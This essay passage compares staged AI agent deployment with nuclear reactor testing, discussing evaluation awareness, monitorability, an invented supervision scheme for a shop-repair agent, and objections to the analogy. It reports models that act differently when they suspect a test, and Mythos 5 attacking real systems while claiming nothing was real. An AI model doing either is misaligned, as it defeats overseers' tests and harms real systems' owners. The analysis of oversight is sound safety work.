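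Reactor tests don't have this problem, because a control rod absorbs neutrons in the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

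A model can consider this possibility and still behave normally. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

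Suppose, as the worst case, that a model never fails when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96 percent of 1,000 test tasks. Only the other 40 tasks then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If all 40 are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate on such tasks is about $3/40$, or 7.5 percent, instead of the 0.3 percent from counting all 1,000. If the model suspected nothing in real use, a next step of 10,000 tasks could bring up to 750 failures instead of 30.

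A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model may take more risks when it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, still advise against ignoring bad behavior in simulations. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Their advice seems right, since Mythos 5 also used the excuse that nothing was real when it attacked real systems.

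Tests may become hardly worth running if a model often suspects that it is being tested. According to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings so that they can look for awareness the model doesn't express. Replaying real conversations also helps, because OpenAI's models suspected a test about as rarely in the replays as in real use.

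### An illustrative scheme for a software agent

The following scheme and its numbers are invented examples. A company wants an agent to repair the software behind its online shop. At every plateau, the agent works on the same systems and may make only changes that the company can quickly undo. Only the supervision and the number of tasks change, so results from one plateau are relevant to the next. To make its predictions, the company first has the agent redo old repair jobs, and engineers judge 5 percent of the repairs unacceptable.

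| | Plateau 1 | Plateau 2 | Plateau 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A person approves each change first | A person checks each change within a day | A person checks a random half within a day |
| Tasks before the next review | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Prediction | Reviewers reject 150 changes | Reviewers reverse 50 changes | Reviewers reverse 33 of the 650 they check |
| Level 2 criterion | 120 to 180 rejected | 35 to 65 reversed | 21 to 44 reversed |
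| Level 1 criterion | No change that would have caused a major outage; no attempt to exceed the agent's access | No major outage; no attempt to exceed the agent's access | Same as plateau 2 |
| Who releases the agent to the next step | Head of operations | Head of operations and an outside reviewer | Head of operations and an outside reviewer |

The number of tasks comes from the $3/n$ bound. After 3,000 clean tasks, there should be at most about one serious failure in the next 1,000. After 4,000 clean tasks, there should be at most about one in the next 1,300.

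If the agent misses a Level 1 criterion, the company stops it at once. It may then let the agent resume, but only under the supervision used at an earlier plateau where it is still safe. After a repair, the count starts again from zero, because the repaired agent may behave differently. After a Level 2 miss, the agent can continue at the same plateau, but it can't move up until staff have explained the result. Too few rejections also count as a miss, since reviewers may have stopped reading the changes. To check whether reviewers are catching faults, the company mixes 60 deliberately faulty changes into their work. If they catch all 60, they probably miss fewer than 5 percent of such faults.

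The head of operations decides because their staff have to deal with any outage. The leader of the agent project can recommend a release but can't approve one. At Watts Bar, by contrast, the manager of the test program chaired the review group. The outside reviewer reads the agent's logs directly and can refuse a release.

This scheme would deal with ordinary mistakes much better than with an agent that misuses its access in rare situations. Predicting that 5 percent of repairs will be bad doesn't help prevent such misuse. The company would have to use technical controls to limit access, since an agent may misread or ignore instructions. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

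### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, consider nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the four industries they examine, because an accident in either could cause more damage than the industry could pay for. They acknowledge critics who point out that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes, but reply that they are comparing AI with civilian power plants. This reply addresses the arms race but not the rest of the objection, since a power plant also has one operator, a fixed site and physical limits.

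One of the clearest differences is that a second reactor takes years to build, while a company can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes. A cap on copies works only if the company controls the computers they run on and keeps the model from being stolen. Copying also makes one part of testing easier, because two copies of a model have identical parameters, whereas Southern had to show that workers had built Vogtle's cooling system like the one in China. The company still has to compare the copies' tools, instructions and tasks.

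Critics can also argue that a reactor has one purpose, so engineers can list most of the disturbances it must withstand, while people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. This objection is strong against any claim that a chat assistant is safe in general, but weaker for an agent with a defined job. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear software, favors borrowing methods from safety-critical engineering. In 2023 she proposed that developers define the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate and assess the hazards there. That makes testing more manageable, but developers also have to keep the system within those conditions. In Anthropic's four exercises, the instructions never stated which systems the models were allowed to attack.

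Competition is a serious obstacle to voluntary holds, as Anthropic argued when it narrowed its promise to pause. This is an argument for applying the same rules to every developer, not a reason to think the tests themselves are uninformative.

Kierans and colleagues, who focus more on how companies govern themselves than on reactor tests, cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, when formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. That lesson doesn't depend on physics, so it also applies to the illustrative scheme, where a company could pass all three plateaus by leaving out the test it expected to fail.

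The comparison fails most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. Other people can then remove its safeguards, give it new tools and run as many copies as they can afford, and the developer can't recall the copies. Shoreham's owner couldn't undo the contamination from low-power tests, but it could still shut the reactor down. A developer can test a model in stages before publishing the weights, but it can't enforce a hold point afterwards. Before publishing, it would therefore have to judge whether the model is safe at the highest level of autonomy and scale that anyone else might give it.
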